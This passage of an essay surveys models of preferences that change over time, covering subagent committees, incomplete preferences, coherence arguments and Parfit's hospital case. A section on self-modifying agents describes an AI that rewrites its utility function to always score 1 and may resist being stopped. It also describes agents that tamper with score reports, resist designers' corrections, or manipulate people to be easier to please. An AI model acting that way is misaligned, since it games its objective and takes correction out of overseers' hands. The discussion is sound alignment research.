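Worley said this was probably correct, and that he might have claimed too much in trying to show what was wrong with preference models. He still thought that we need to know how neurons produce what people recognise as value, as well as understanding the higher level. In another exchange about the agenda, he pointed out that some preferences stay hidden because nobody has the data to infer them from behavior, and that someone who understood the process behind them might find them in advance. For example, Dana may prefer skiing to sailing even though nobody has ever offered her either.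 The dispositional account lets us say that she has this preference now, while a strict pattern account doesn't until she chooses.

If the commenter is right, a preference, like a habit, has only approximate dates. It may start in the spring and fade by autumn without starting at any exact moment, just as no single cigarette makes someone a smoker. A time-indexed model with a ranking for every minute would then be more precise than the preference it describes.

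Worley's agenda also mentions a trade-off between general and specific preferences, which affects how precisely to date them. "I like cake better than cookies" is general, and "I like cake better than cookies at this precise moment" is specific. Suppose Dana picks cake over cookies at a party, cookies over fruit on a train, and fruit over cake after a heavy lunch. Each choice makes sense in its context, but ignoring the occasions produces a cycle, which no utility function can represent. Including the occasions removes the cycle, but the three preferences are then little help in predicting what she will want tomorrow.

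### Something she is learning about

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people have beliefs about their values and revise those beliefs as they would any others. They take as evidence the way people talk about their own wants. Someone might say that she thought she wanted a thing, tried it, and found it disappointing, or that what she pursued for years was more a social script than anything she valued. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a person's values from what she says she wants, what she chooses, and how good she feels at the moment, though they regard what people say and do as useful but fallible indications of their values.

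The title refers to an old philosophical problem. Facts about how the world is don't seem to settle how it ought to be, so it is unclear what could count as evidence about values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are the evidence. In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Next he hears that they are healthy and raises it again without any new reward signal, because he already believes that health is valuable. Finally he reflects that his disgust may have come from his automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth and not from his values, so he partly undoes the earlier reduction.

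The last step uses a standard pattern of reasoning called explaining away. Suppose Dana feels disgusted by escamoles, and that either of two independent causes would be enough to disgust her. Beforehand, she thought there was a 30% chance that eating them was against her values and a 50% chance that she had an inborn aversion to eating insects. The chance of at least one cause was 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so her disgust raises the chance that eating escamoles is against her values to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%. If she then learns that she has the aversion, that chance goes back to 30%, because the aversion would have disgusted her whether or not eating them was against her values.

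On this account, Dana's sister could be right about the gym even if Dana disagrees. Dana would have her values during the meeting and while she sleeps, and her longing for the sofa on Friday would be evidence about them, though perhaps misleading. This account fits the timeless model because a change in what she wants can be a correction to her estimate of values that have not changed.

It remains unclear what she is estimating. The follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares a person's values to an object in a computer-generated video. The object exists nowhere outside the screen, yet a viewer can discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. A description of the images as views of one object is also much shorter than a list of every image. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, similarly, a person has values to the extent that one consistent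 valuation compactly describes many of her reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, and that if people's reward signals don't compress well, a sceptic about values would be right.

Values of this kind can change. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples, because the body then sends different reward signals for a long time. They contrast this with someone who thinks he values power but turns out to be squeamish about mistreating people to get it. If he would have been squeamish all along, his values haven't changed and he was wrong about them.

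Their test can help decide between one ranking and several. Suppose Dana's reward signals favor either the gym or the sofa on each of 100 Fridays. If they favor the gym on the first 50 and the sofa on the last 50, two rankings and the date of the switch describe all 100, and it is natural to say that her values changed. If they favor the gym whenever she has slept well and the sofa whenever she hasn't, one ranking that takes sleep into account describes them more simply than two rankings with dozens of switches. A commenter raised the similar case of rats, which dislike salt but come to like it when their bodies run short of it, and preferred to say that the rats had valued a stable internal balance throughout. A reply accepted this to the extent that one valuation compresses the rats' rewards better than two.

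The evidence for Dana's values is a long run of reward signals, so no fact about noon on Tuesday alone determines what those values are. Patterns in behavior raise the same difficulty, though it may be milder here because rewards arrive much more often than Friday evenings.

Compression also doesn't always pick out one answer. Another commenter imagined someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. The commenter argued that all possible evidence would fit two descriptions of her: she values singing and illness distorts her reward signals, or she values singing only while healthy. Someone replied that values are like the temperature of a gas in a statistical model, which remains slightly uncertain even after the speed of every particle has been measured. But the remaining estimates of the temperature are all close together, whereas the two descriptions of the singer differ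 on whether she has any reason to sing when she is ill.

Drugs raise the same problem. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as interference, like half of a television screen turning blue, because drugs are a well-known way of disturbing reward signals. A commenter objected that some people say the drug is wonderful and that they value it. The commenter thinks people call the urge their own desire if they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, and an intrusion if they don't. If so, a person's feelings partly determine which of her feelings count as evidence.

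### Where the learning leads

One reader thought that Wentworth and Lorell had misdescribed the escamoles example. In this reader's view, someone who expects to enjoy a thing and doesn't has learned something about the thing, while someone who gives up what she valued as a teenager has herself changed. Another reader suggested that before tasting escamoles a person has no particular value for them, but does have a way of forming values that would lead her to like them in most normal circumstances. If so, the lasting part of Dana is the process that produces her rankings, and that process can support a timeless ranking only if it eventually arrives at one.

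Byrnes sees no obvious reason why moral reflection should lead to a single result. He says he is no expert on the philosophy of moral reflection, but he thinks moral and ordinary wants are built from the same valences. He contrasts reflection with mathematics, where what follows from a set of axioms is fixed before anyone proves it, so the proofs can be done in any order. In reflection, coming to like a way of thinking changes how the rest of the reflection goes. Suppose Dana decides she likes the idea of trusting her gut, and an hour later shrugs off a careful argument for exercise. If she had heard the argument first, it might have persuaded her and made her suspicious of her gut. From the same starting point, she could end up trusting her gut or distrusting it, or keep going round in circles. Byrnes also guesses that people end up in different places, partly because their innate drives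 differ in strength.

Wentworth and Lorell's account of learning doesn't depend on convergence. They later clarified that people reason as though they had real values to learn about, which leaves open whether they do. The timeless model, however, needs reflection to lead to the same ranking whenever it begins. If Dana would reach the same ranking whether she began reflecting in March or in November, that ranking could serve as her undated one, even if she never finished reflecting. If she would reach different rankings, then she is learning about different things in March and November, and her values need dates as much as her desires do.

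## Rankings that depend on the agent's present state

If Dana's values must be indexed by time, a model of her needs more than a list of dated rankings. The list could record that she preferred the gym in March and the sofa in November, but it couldn't be used to predict her preference in December. To predict that, the model needs a rule that relates her ranking at one date to her ranking at the next.

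### A state, a ranking and a rule for what comes next

At any date, we can divide the world state into Dana's surroundings, w, and her interior, m, which covers everything inside her that affects how she compares things. Together they determine her option set, O(w, m), meaning everything she can do from there. Her interior determines her ranking, ≽ₘ. She picks an option, a, and a transition rule gives the next state:

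T(w, m, a) = (w′, m′).

The new state has its own option set and its own ranking, and the process repeats. If chance plays a part, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state.

On her free afternoon, Dana valued a walk at 14 − 2h, reading at 9 and eating bread at 4 + 4h, where h was her hunger. Suppose now that she compares her options instantly and does one thing each hour. A walk adds 2 to her hunger, reading adds 1, and eating the bread resets it to 0. She has only enough bread for one meal.

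| Hour | Hunger | Walk | Book | Bread | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 4 | walk |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 12 | bread |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 9 | none left | walk |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 9 | none left | walk |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | none left | book |

In hours 2 and 4 the agent is equally hungry and has the same ranking, but she chooses differently because the bread is gone by hour 4. In hours 3 and 5 she has the same options, but she chooses differently because her ranking has changed.

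A timeless model can explain hours 2 and 4, as it could explain the house seller's falling prices, because it lets the surroundings and the option set change. But it keeps the ranking fixed, which amounts to assuming that m never changes or that changes in m don't matter. It therefore can't explain hours 3 and 5 unless we describe the options differently.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with this structure for people whose preferences change while an AI system is helping them. The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time that has a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) for the state and one fixed reward function. It adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each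 θ has its own reward function. The standard model is the special case in which θ has only one possible value.

Dana's three formulas never change, but they can't serve as one undated ranking, because they only rank options within a row of the table. We can't use them to decide whether a walk at h = 0 is better than bread at h = 2. Comparing the scores of 14 and 12 doesn't settle this, because we could double every number in the second row without changing any of her choices, and the bread would then score 24. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that adding θ to the description of the state doesn't settle which θ we should use to evaluate an outcome.

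Both kinds of model usually assume that someone has listed all the options in advance. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, give an example that breaks this assumption. A woman who prefers fish to soup eats a soup she finds delicious, asks what is in it, and learns that it contains turmeric, which she had never heard of. She now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. Her old ranking couldn't include soup with turmeric because, they argue, nobody can want something she has no idea of. She has also revised that ranking as well as added to it, since she used to rank fish above soup in general. A time-indexed model can allow for this by letting the list of outcomes depend on m, but whoever writes the transition rule still has to know about turmeric beforehand.

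### The pizza agent

Dana gets hungry whether she wants to or not, but John Wentworth describes a simpler agent in *Why Subagents?*, whose ranking depends only on what it already has. The agent chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to one. If it has pepperoni or mushroom, it won't trade one for the other.

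When this agent has a pepperoni pizza, it ranks the options from best to worst as both toppings, pepperoni, mushroom, and cheese. When it has a mushroom pizza, it ranks mushroom above pepperoni, and the rest of the order stays the same. If it accepts a trade, it then uses the ranking that goes with its new pizza.

No utility function over the four pizzas can represent both rankings, because it would have to put pepperoni both above and below another pizza. Dana's rankings on Monday and Friday conflict in the same way.

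We could try giving the two pizzas equal utility and adding that the agent doesn't bother to swap when two options tie. For these four pizzas, that works. It stops working if we add a slightly better pepperoni pizza, say with fresh basil. The agent prefers this to ordinary pepperoni, but still won't swap it for mushroom or mushroom for it. Mushroom would have to tie with both pepperoni pizzas, so they would have to tie with each other, yet the agent prefers the one with basil. Wentworth therefore describes its preferences as incomplete: between pepperoni and mushroom, it has neither a preference nor a tie. (It can regain a utility function if the outcomes include which pizza it had before.)

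People sometimes show status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what they have. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain this bias.

The pizza agent's preferences contain no cycle, unlike those of the stamp collector in the money pump. The pizza agent will trade cheese for one topping, and one topping for two, so after at most two trades it has both toppings and stops. In general, an agent that only makes trades it strictly prefers, and whose preferences contain no cycles, never returns to something it gave up, so nobody can charge it repeatedly for the same series of trades.

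This protection comes from the transition rule. One commenter on the post imagined an agent with the opposite habit, which always prefers the one of two toppings it doesn't have. This agent could lose money even though its ranking is never cyclic. At a penny a swap, a hundred swaps would cost it a dollar and leave it with the pizza it started with.

### A committee whose members have vetoes

Wentworth shows that a committee of two people who never change their minds would behave just like the pizza agent. One member scores a pizza 1 if it has pepperoni and 0 if it doesn't, and the other does the same for mushroom. The committee accepts a trade if at least one member gains and neither loses.

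Cheese scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1), with the pepperoni lover's score first and the mushroom lover's second. The committee accepts a trade from cheese to pepperoni because it raises one score and lowers neither. The pepperoni lover vetoes a trade from pepperoni to mushroom because it lowers the first score, and the mushroom lover vetoes the reverse because it lowers the second. An agent's ranking can therefore depend on its present state even if each of its parts has a timeless ranking.

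A large enough committee can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The order dimension is the smallest number of members needed. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau gives a related result for an agent whose preferences don't change over time. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utility functions represents the agent's preferences, instead of a single one.

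Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Suppose a market consists of Ann and Ben, and apples and loaves cost $1 each. Ann always spends three quarters of her money on apples and the rest on bread, and Ben does the reverse. They have $50 each and bet each other $30 on a football match. If Ann wins, she has $80 and Ben has $20, and together they buy 65 apples and 35 loaves. If Ben wins, they buy 35 apples and 65 loaves. Someone who knew only the prices and the $100 total would see the market make different choices from the same options.

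The division of money between Ann and Ben is the market's internal state, m. Outsiders don't trade with the market for a different division, and it won't change from within, because whoever has the money would veto giving it away. Economists say a market like this has no representative agent, meaning no single utility function describes its overall behavior.

### What the committee leaves open

Suppose the pizza agent has plain cheese and is offered a choice between pepperoni and mushroom. Neither member would object to either trade, so the model doesn't determine which one the agent takes. A commenter added that if the agent picks pepperoni here but refuses to swap mushroom for pepperoni, its choice depends on how someone presents the offer. It is also unclear how close the agent has to get to a mushroom pizza before it "has" one.

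Wentworth replied that the answer depends on the agent's internal structure, which its preferences leave out. The same is true of markets. If someone offers $5,000 for five shares, the shares could come from any of the traders who own some, and economists add further rules to narrow down the possibilities. A coin toss could settle the pizza agent's choice, but the result would also determine its ranking from then on, so a model without a rule for this case can't predict the agent's later choices either.

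The committee may also need too many members. If there are 20 toppings and the agent won't give up any topping it has, it needs 20 members to deal with 1,048,576 possible pizzas. That is manageable, but the real world has many more features. One commenter used a mathematical result that, for random orderings, the number of members grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. If the features are the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms of the Earth, the committee would have about 10²⁵ members. Another commenter replied that human preferences are far from random. We seem to care about a fairly small number of things, and a committee could have one member for each.

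Even if a small committee could reproduce all of Dana's choices, that wouldn't mean her brain contains one. Wentworth suspects that a complete brain scan would reveal several negotiating parts rather than a single optimiser, but this is a guess about mechanism, and the argument from behavior can't establish whether it is right.

### Why the members might give up their vetoes

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that committee members can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and score the toppings as follows.

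| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. If each gives up his veto, they can make both trades.

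Whether both of them gain depends on the offers they get. In a simplified version, they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and with anchovy otherwise. They get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
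| Both give them up | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability ⅓ | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 1.5 | 2.75 |

David would refuse the second agreement because he would lose too much anchovy. Under the third agreement, they draw a random number when they sign, and David gives up his veto only a third of the time. They end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but they get pepperoni whenever they would have had mushroom, so both of them gain.

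Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The pizza agent fits this pattern once we add the basil. Such an agent can add the missing preferences at random, with probabilities chosen so that C stays as likely as before and some of the chance of A shifts to B. If an agent's preferences don't contain this pattern, a utility function with ties can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit or rewrite itself until it has a utility function. If they are right, many agents whose rankings depend on their present state will tend to end up with one undated ranking.

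This argument is presented as an outline, not a full proof, with a list of several problems. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both. They also ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. If they planned ahead when trading too, they might want a mushroom pizza in order to swap it for sausage later, and the mushroom pizza would lose value to them as time ran out. They would then have to value "mushroom pizza at time t", though their final tastes would stay the same.

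Foresight can also help agents with incomplete preferences avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that leave an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another strategy it could have followed. Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down, so he has a stake in whether such preferences last. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, he denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule that lets an agent avoid such strategies without completing its preferences. The agent considers whole plans, keeps those it finds acceptable now, and picks any of these that was not worse than another of them from an earlier point of view.

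Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they will be able to swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. They both prefer making the two trades to keeping the mushroom, so under Petersen's rule they make both trades without a contract. If mushroom and anchovy were the only pizzas on offer, John and David would still have no preference between them. Bradley also concludes in *Pick the sugar* that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. The example there is a person who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari.

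Wentworth objected to an earlier rule of this kind because agents often don't know which trades will come up. Petersen's results cover agents who can assign probabilities to future offers. For agents who haven't thought of some of the offers, Petersen proves that, in cases without chance events, there is a limit to how far their choices can shift towards those of an agent with complete preferences, and that they don't shift at all if no new options appear.

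Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest when a process with foresight sets the preferences of an agent that lacks it, as evolution or a designer might. It is weaker for an agent that can plan its own trades. The argument also assumes that the members can sign any contract they like. But Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue in *More is Less* that people sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose, because a clause covering one event can make it harder to renegotiate when something else happens.

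Petersen's rule shows that an agent can safely keep its incomplete preferences, but not that it has any reason to. If an agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, forming a preference won't lead it to do anything it now objects to. But if an agent that strictly prefers pepperoni came to prefer mushroom, it would later choose what it now considers the worse pizza.

### Agents that choose their next utility function

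In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues stated this argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails.

At each step t, their agent chooses a move in the world and the utility function, uₜ₊₁, that it will have at the next step. To keep its current utility function, it sets uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The agent's interior here is its utility function, and the transition rule lets the agent choose any m′. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1 based on everything that has happened so far. The agent adds up the expected scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay.

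Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating this sum. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function and assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also scores every step with its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its later self will act on the utility function it has then.

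In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.5 a step on average, and careless play earns 0.1.

| Agent | Value of staying as it is | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | rewrites itself |
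| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | refuses |

Good play forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The hedonistic agent counts a score of 1 at every step after the rewrite, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible. Once it has rewritten itself, it has no reason to play well. At worst, its only goal may be to survive and keep receiving perfect scores, which would make it hard to stop.

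The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after rewriting its utility function, so it expects a total of 5 whether or not it does. Because it is indifferent, it might rewrite the function by accident. The realistic agent expects that after a rewrite its later self won't care about winning. It would earn 0.5 for the present move and 0.1 for each later step, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.4. This is less than the 5 it expects without the rewrite, so it leaves its utility function alone.

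Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the standard of its first utility function. The agent gives every observation some chance of happening, so adopting a policy that would do worse after any one of them would have a lower expected value than staying as it is, and an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that such an agent won't modify itself, but the proof assumes that the agent changes itself only if doing so is strictly better.

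The realistic agent could have a different ranking at every date but keeps the one it started with, so a timeless model describes its choices well. But the hedonistic agent gains by changing what it wants. Carroll and colleagues find a similar incentive in AI systems that try to satisfy whatever preferences a person has at each moment, because such a system can sometimes score higher by making the person easier to please.

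### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the agent to know what each rewrite would do to it. Everitt and colleagues say a better theory would let the agent learn this from experience. They also assume that its utility functions and observations don't depend on which rewrites it has made. This may not hold for an embedded agent. If a sponsor could read its code and would pay for its chess lessons only if it sincerely preferred draughts, its love of chess might give it a reason to rewrite itself to prefer draughts.

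The proof also does not stop an agent from cheating in other ways. The chess player might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports the score. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a further danger for agents that can change how they learn, which is that a rewrite that improves an agent's performance now can make it worse at learning from later corrections. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the formal results on self-modification as conditional on assumptions of this sort.

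Keeping one's goals also has drawbacks. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant it to revise its utility function as it learned more about what they wanted, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes goals meant to avoid this. With some of these goals, the chance that an update will arrive through an agreed channel never affects which actions are best, so the agent has no reason to block the update or to bring it about.

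In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent changes only when it chooses to. The model leaves out changes that come from outside the agent's choices, such as the effect of hunger on Dana's ranking. At hour 3 she prefers the walk to the book, and by hour 5 she prefers the book. She didn't choose this change, so she couldn't refuse it. At hour 3 she can take the change into account, for example by taking a shorter walk, but whether she should depends on how much weight her later ranking deserves.

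## Writing dates and histories into the outcomes

At hour 3 Dana preferred the walk to the book, and at hour 5 she preferred the book. A defender of the timeless model can deny that her ranking changed by treating a walk just after a meal and a walk on an empty stomach as different options. If finer descriptions like these could explain every apparent change of preference, an undated ranking would be enough.

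### Dated goods

Economists have long described goods this way. In *Theory of Value* (1959), Gerard Debreu defined a commodity by its physical characteristics and by where and when it is available. Bread on Tuesday and bread on Friday are different commodities, each with its own price. To deal with uncertainty, he added the event on which delivery depends, so an umbrella delivered on Friday if it rains is a different commodity from one delivered on Friday if it stays dry.

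Someone who eats ice cream in July and soup in January therefore hasn't changed her preferences. She has one ranking of whole lists of dated goods, and it can stay the same all year.

Putting dates on the goods doesn't explain Dana's trouble with the gym. On Monday and on Friday she compares the same two dated goods, the gym on Friday evening and the sofa on Friday evening, but ranks them differently. This can't happen in Debreu's model, because consumers make all their trades at the start, for every date and event. Like Savage's person who decides only once how to live, they never have to rank anything a second time.

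### Stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed that people combine goods with time and skill to produce what they ultimately want, such as health or the enjoyment of music. In their account, tastes for these basic things stay the same over time and differ little between people, but skill grows with practice.

Suppose an hour of television always gives Dana 4 units of amusement. An hour of string quartets gives her 2 units of musical enjoyment when she is a beginner and 6 after she has listened for a hundred hours. She always values a unit of amusement as much as a unit of musical enjoyment. As a beginner, she watches television. If she takes a course that requires a hundred hours of listening, she will choose the quartets from then on. Stigler and Becker would say that she has become better at enjoying quartets, not that she has acquired a taste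 for them. In their explanation of heroin addiction, past use has the opposite effect. It makes each dose less effective, so a user has to take more to feel as good as before.

Nobody can observe a unit of enjoyment, so "her skill tripled" and "her liking tripled" describe the same behavior unless something else distinguishes them. Stigler and Becker link skill to past listening, which an observer can count. They can therefore predict, for instance, that two people with the same income and listening history will respond to prices in much the same way. But if an economist adds another hidden skill whenever a prediction fails, the theory no longer predicts anything.

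The theory doesn't help much with the gym example either. Even if Dana gets worse at enjoying exercise between Monday and Friday, she could have allowed for that on Monday.

### Outcomes with a past

In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley credits Stuart Armstrong with the more general idea that world states are conditional on their causal history, the events that led to them. On this view, Dana prefers an orange to an apple given everything that has happened to her so far, not in general. Worley thinks this solves most of the problems with giving people a complete and transitive ranking. He adds that preferences that hold regardless of the date don't really exist, though people sometimes seem to have them.

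In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, Armstrong says he might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or prefer oranges only if he has been eating apples all week. One ranking of whole weeks can cover such cases. Suppose a piece of fruit is worth 3 to Dana if it differs from yesterday's and 1 if it is the same. She wants an orange after Monday's apple and an apple after Tuesday's orange, and the same function accounts for both preferences. If the first day's fruit is worth 3, alternating for five days gives her 15 and eating apples every day gives her 7.

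Dana's walks and books also fit into a ranking of histories, once someone has decided how much an enjoyable hour when she is hungry counts compared with one when she isn't.

People can also be wrong about what they will want. Armstrong imagines wanting apples today and believing he will want apples tomorrow, when he will actually want oranges. If someone questioned him only today, his answer about tomorrow would be wrong. He takes this as a strong practical reason to assess people's preferences over a period of time. He says a single moment could be enough in theory if the person had a suitable meta-preference (a preference about her own preferences), such as wanting to follow her different tastes at different times. A commenter on the post suggests that such meta-preferences are essential for working out what people want, but also contain much of the real inconsistency in human desires.

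Armstrong's larger research agenda also leads to a ranking of histories. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he starts from simple comparisons that people make at particular moments, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. He then combines them, beginning with the highest-level meta-preferences, into a single undated utility function over world histories.

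### A utility function for every policy

Ranking whole histories makes the timeless model very hard to refute. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to histories in which the agent follows the policy at every step and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible score, so the policy maximises expected utility.

Suppose Dana goes to the gym on odd dates and stays at home on even ones. If outcomes include the date, her behaviour maximises some utility function.

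Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses a version that scores each action separately, giving it 1 if the policy would choose it after everything that has happened and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to whole histories. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

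Shah was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, meaning they will look as if they maximise expected utility. If every possible agent fits that description, we can't use it to predict how such agents will behave. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right, though the issue is more complicated than he suggests. Its author later lost confidence in the post's two definitions but stood by the general conclusion.

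Even the stamp collector from the money pump escapes criticism if she ranks histories. *A confusion about preference orderings* starts with states that include everything an agent cares about. If the collector returns to the same state, nothing she cares about has got worse. If she cares about her money, then "stamp A and $10" and "stamp A and $9.70" are different states, so she hasn't returned to the same state. A collector who could plan ahead would also see the loss coming and stop trading.

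One commenter on that post went further, arguing that if preferences are about the whole past and future of the world, someone who goes round the cycle forever may like that strange history, and could be rational even if she pays each time. The commenter concluded that the money pump works only with further assumptions, such as that the collector's past trades don't affect what she wants to trade now.

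Once outcomes include dates and histories, no behavior can contradict the timeless model, because it no longer rules anything out. It fits a collector with cyclic preferences, one who changes her mind between swaps and one who enjoys giving money to stamp dealers, so it can't help us tell them apart. It doesn't help us predict behavior either. A useful ranking is much shorter than the behavior it explains, but to write down the function that gives a 1 to Savage's kind of plan for ten choices, we would already need to know all 1,023 of the plan's instructions.

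We can make the model informative again by restricting what counts as an outcome. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps and cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the states are the gym, the park and home, Dana can always get from any one to any other, and her policy is to stay where she is. If this policy is optimal, she must find the gym at least as good as home, because when she starts at the gym she stays there even though she could have ended up at home. By the same reasoning, she must find home at least as good as the gym, and the park exactly as good as either. Her policy is therefore optimal only if all three states have the same value, in which case every policy is equally good.

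The difficulty disappears if we can give each step its own reward, because a point for each step she stays put makes her policy optimal.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) rejects Shah's conclusion about goals. She argues that coherence arguments push agents towards having goals, even though we could describe a creature twitching on the ground as wanting to make exactly those twitches. The creature is a problem for the timeless model because the function we invented for it needn't correspond to anything inside it. The same is true of Dana's function for barking at the postman.

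### How much detail to include

Worley's trade-off between general and specific preferences is a mild form of the same problem. Suppose an observer has recorded twenty of Dana's choices between cake and cookies. "Cake over cookies" gets 15 of them right. "Cake over cookies, except after a heavy lunch" gets 19 right. A list of what she preferred on each date gets all 20 right but makes no prediction about the twenty-first. The rule about lunch is the most useful of the three because it is only slightly longer than the simplest rule and Dana will have heavy lunches again. Adding a condition can therefore improve a timeless model if the condition recurs, but a model that ties each preference to a single occasion can't be used to predict any other.

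We can't choose the right level of detail by consistency alone. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* points out that we can always make inconsistent preferences consistent by letting them depend on the time or some other variable. Every mood swing and minor bias counts as a true preference if we make too many distinctions. But with too few, we reduce what a person cares about to a few interchangeable quantities, and might conclude that she would give up all her friendships for a constant supply of delicious food.

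According to the post, we use our meta-preferences to decide which of our desires are true preferences and which are biases. Dana may be happy that her taste in fruit varies but wish that her enthusiasm for the gym didn't. This seems a sensible way to decide how to describe her options. But she also holds her meta-preferences at particular times. If on Friday she also wants to be the sort of person who relaxes on Fridays, she can't use them to decide which day's ranking to follow.

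### Ten hours on Tuesday or one on Wednesday

All these repairs add information about what happens in the world, but some preferences change even when that information stays the same. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. Patients have to be awake for it, and afterwards a drug makes them forget it. A nurse tells him that either he had his operation yesterday and it lasted ten hours, or he will have it later today and it will last one hour. While she goes to find out which, he hopes he has already had the ten-hour operation.

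Dana now takes his place, and the outcomes include dates. In history 1, she has ten hours of pain on Tuesday. In history 2, she has one hour of pain on Wednesday afternoon. On Monday she prefers history 2, because it contains nine fewer hours of pain. On Wednesday morning she wakes up with no memory of Tuesday and prefers history 1, because in that history her pain is already over.

As with the gym and the sofa, no single utility function can represent both preferences. Describing the options more finely won't help, because each history already contains every event from the beginning of the world to the end, including everything Dana feels on Monday and on Wednesday. On Monday she already knew when each operation would take place and how long it would last, and she could have predicted what she would hope for on Wednesday. Since then she has learned only that it is now Wednesday, which is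 a fact about where she is in history, not about what either history contains.

Dana will be relieved or disappointed when the nurse comes back, and the attitude behind her hope on Wednesday can also affect her choices, such as whether to take a pill that would alter an operation still to come. These are reasons to count the hope as a preference, although an economist who recognises only preferences revealed by choice might dismiss it because nobody can choose to have had an operation yesterday.

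### Adding the agent's position

The timeless model can represent Dana's preferences if it ranks each history together with her position in it. Philosophers call a world with a person and a time marked in it a centred world. Suppose Dana loses one unit of utility for every hour of pain still ahead of her.

| Where Dana is | History 1 | History 2 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −10 | −1 | history 2 |
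| Wednesday morning | 0 | −1 | history 1 |
| Wednesday evening | 0 | 0 | neither |

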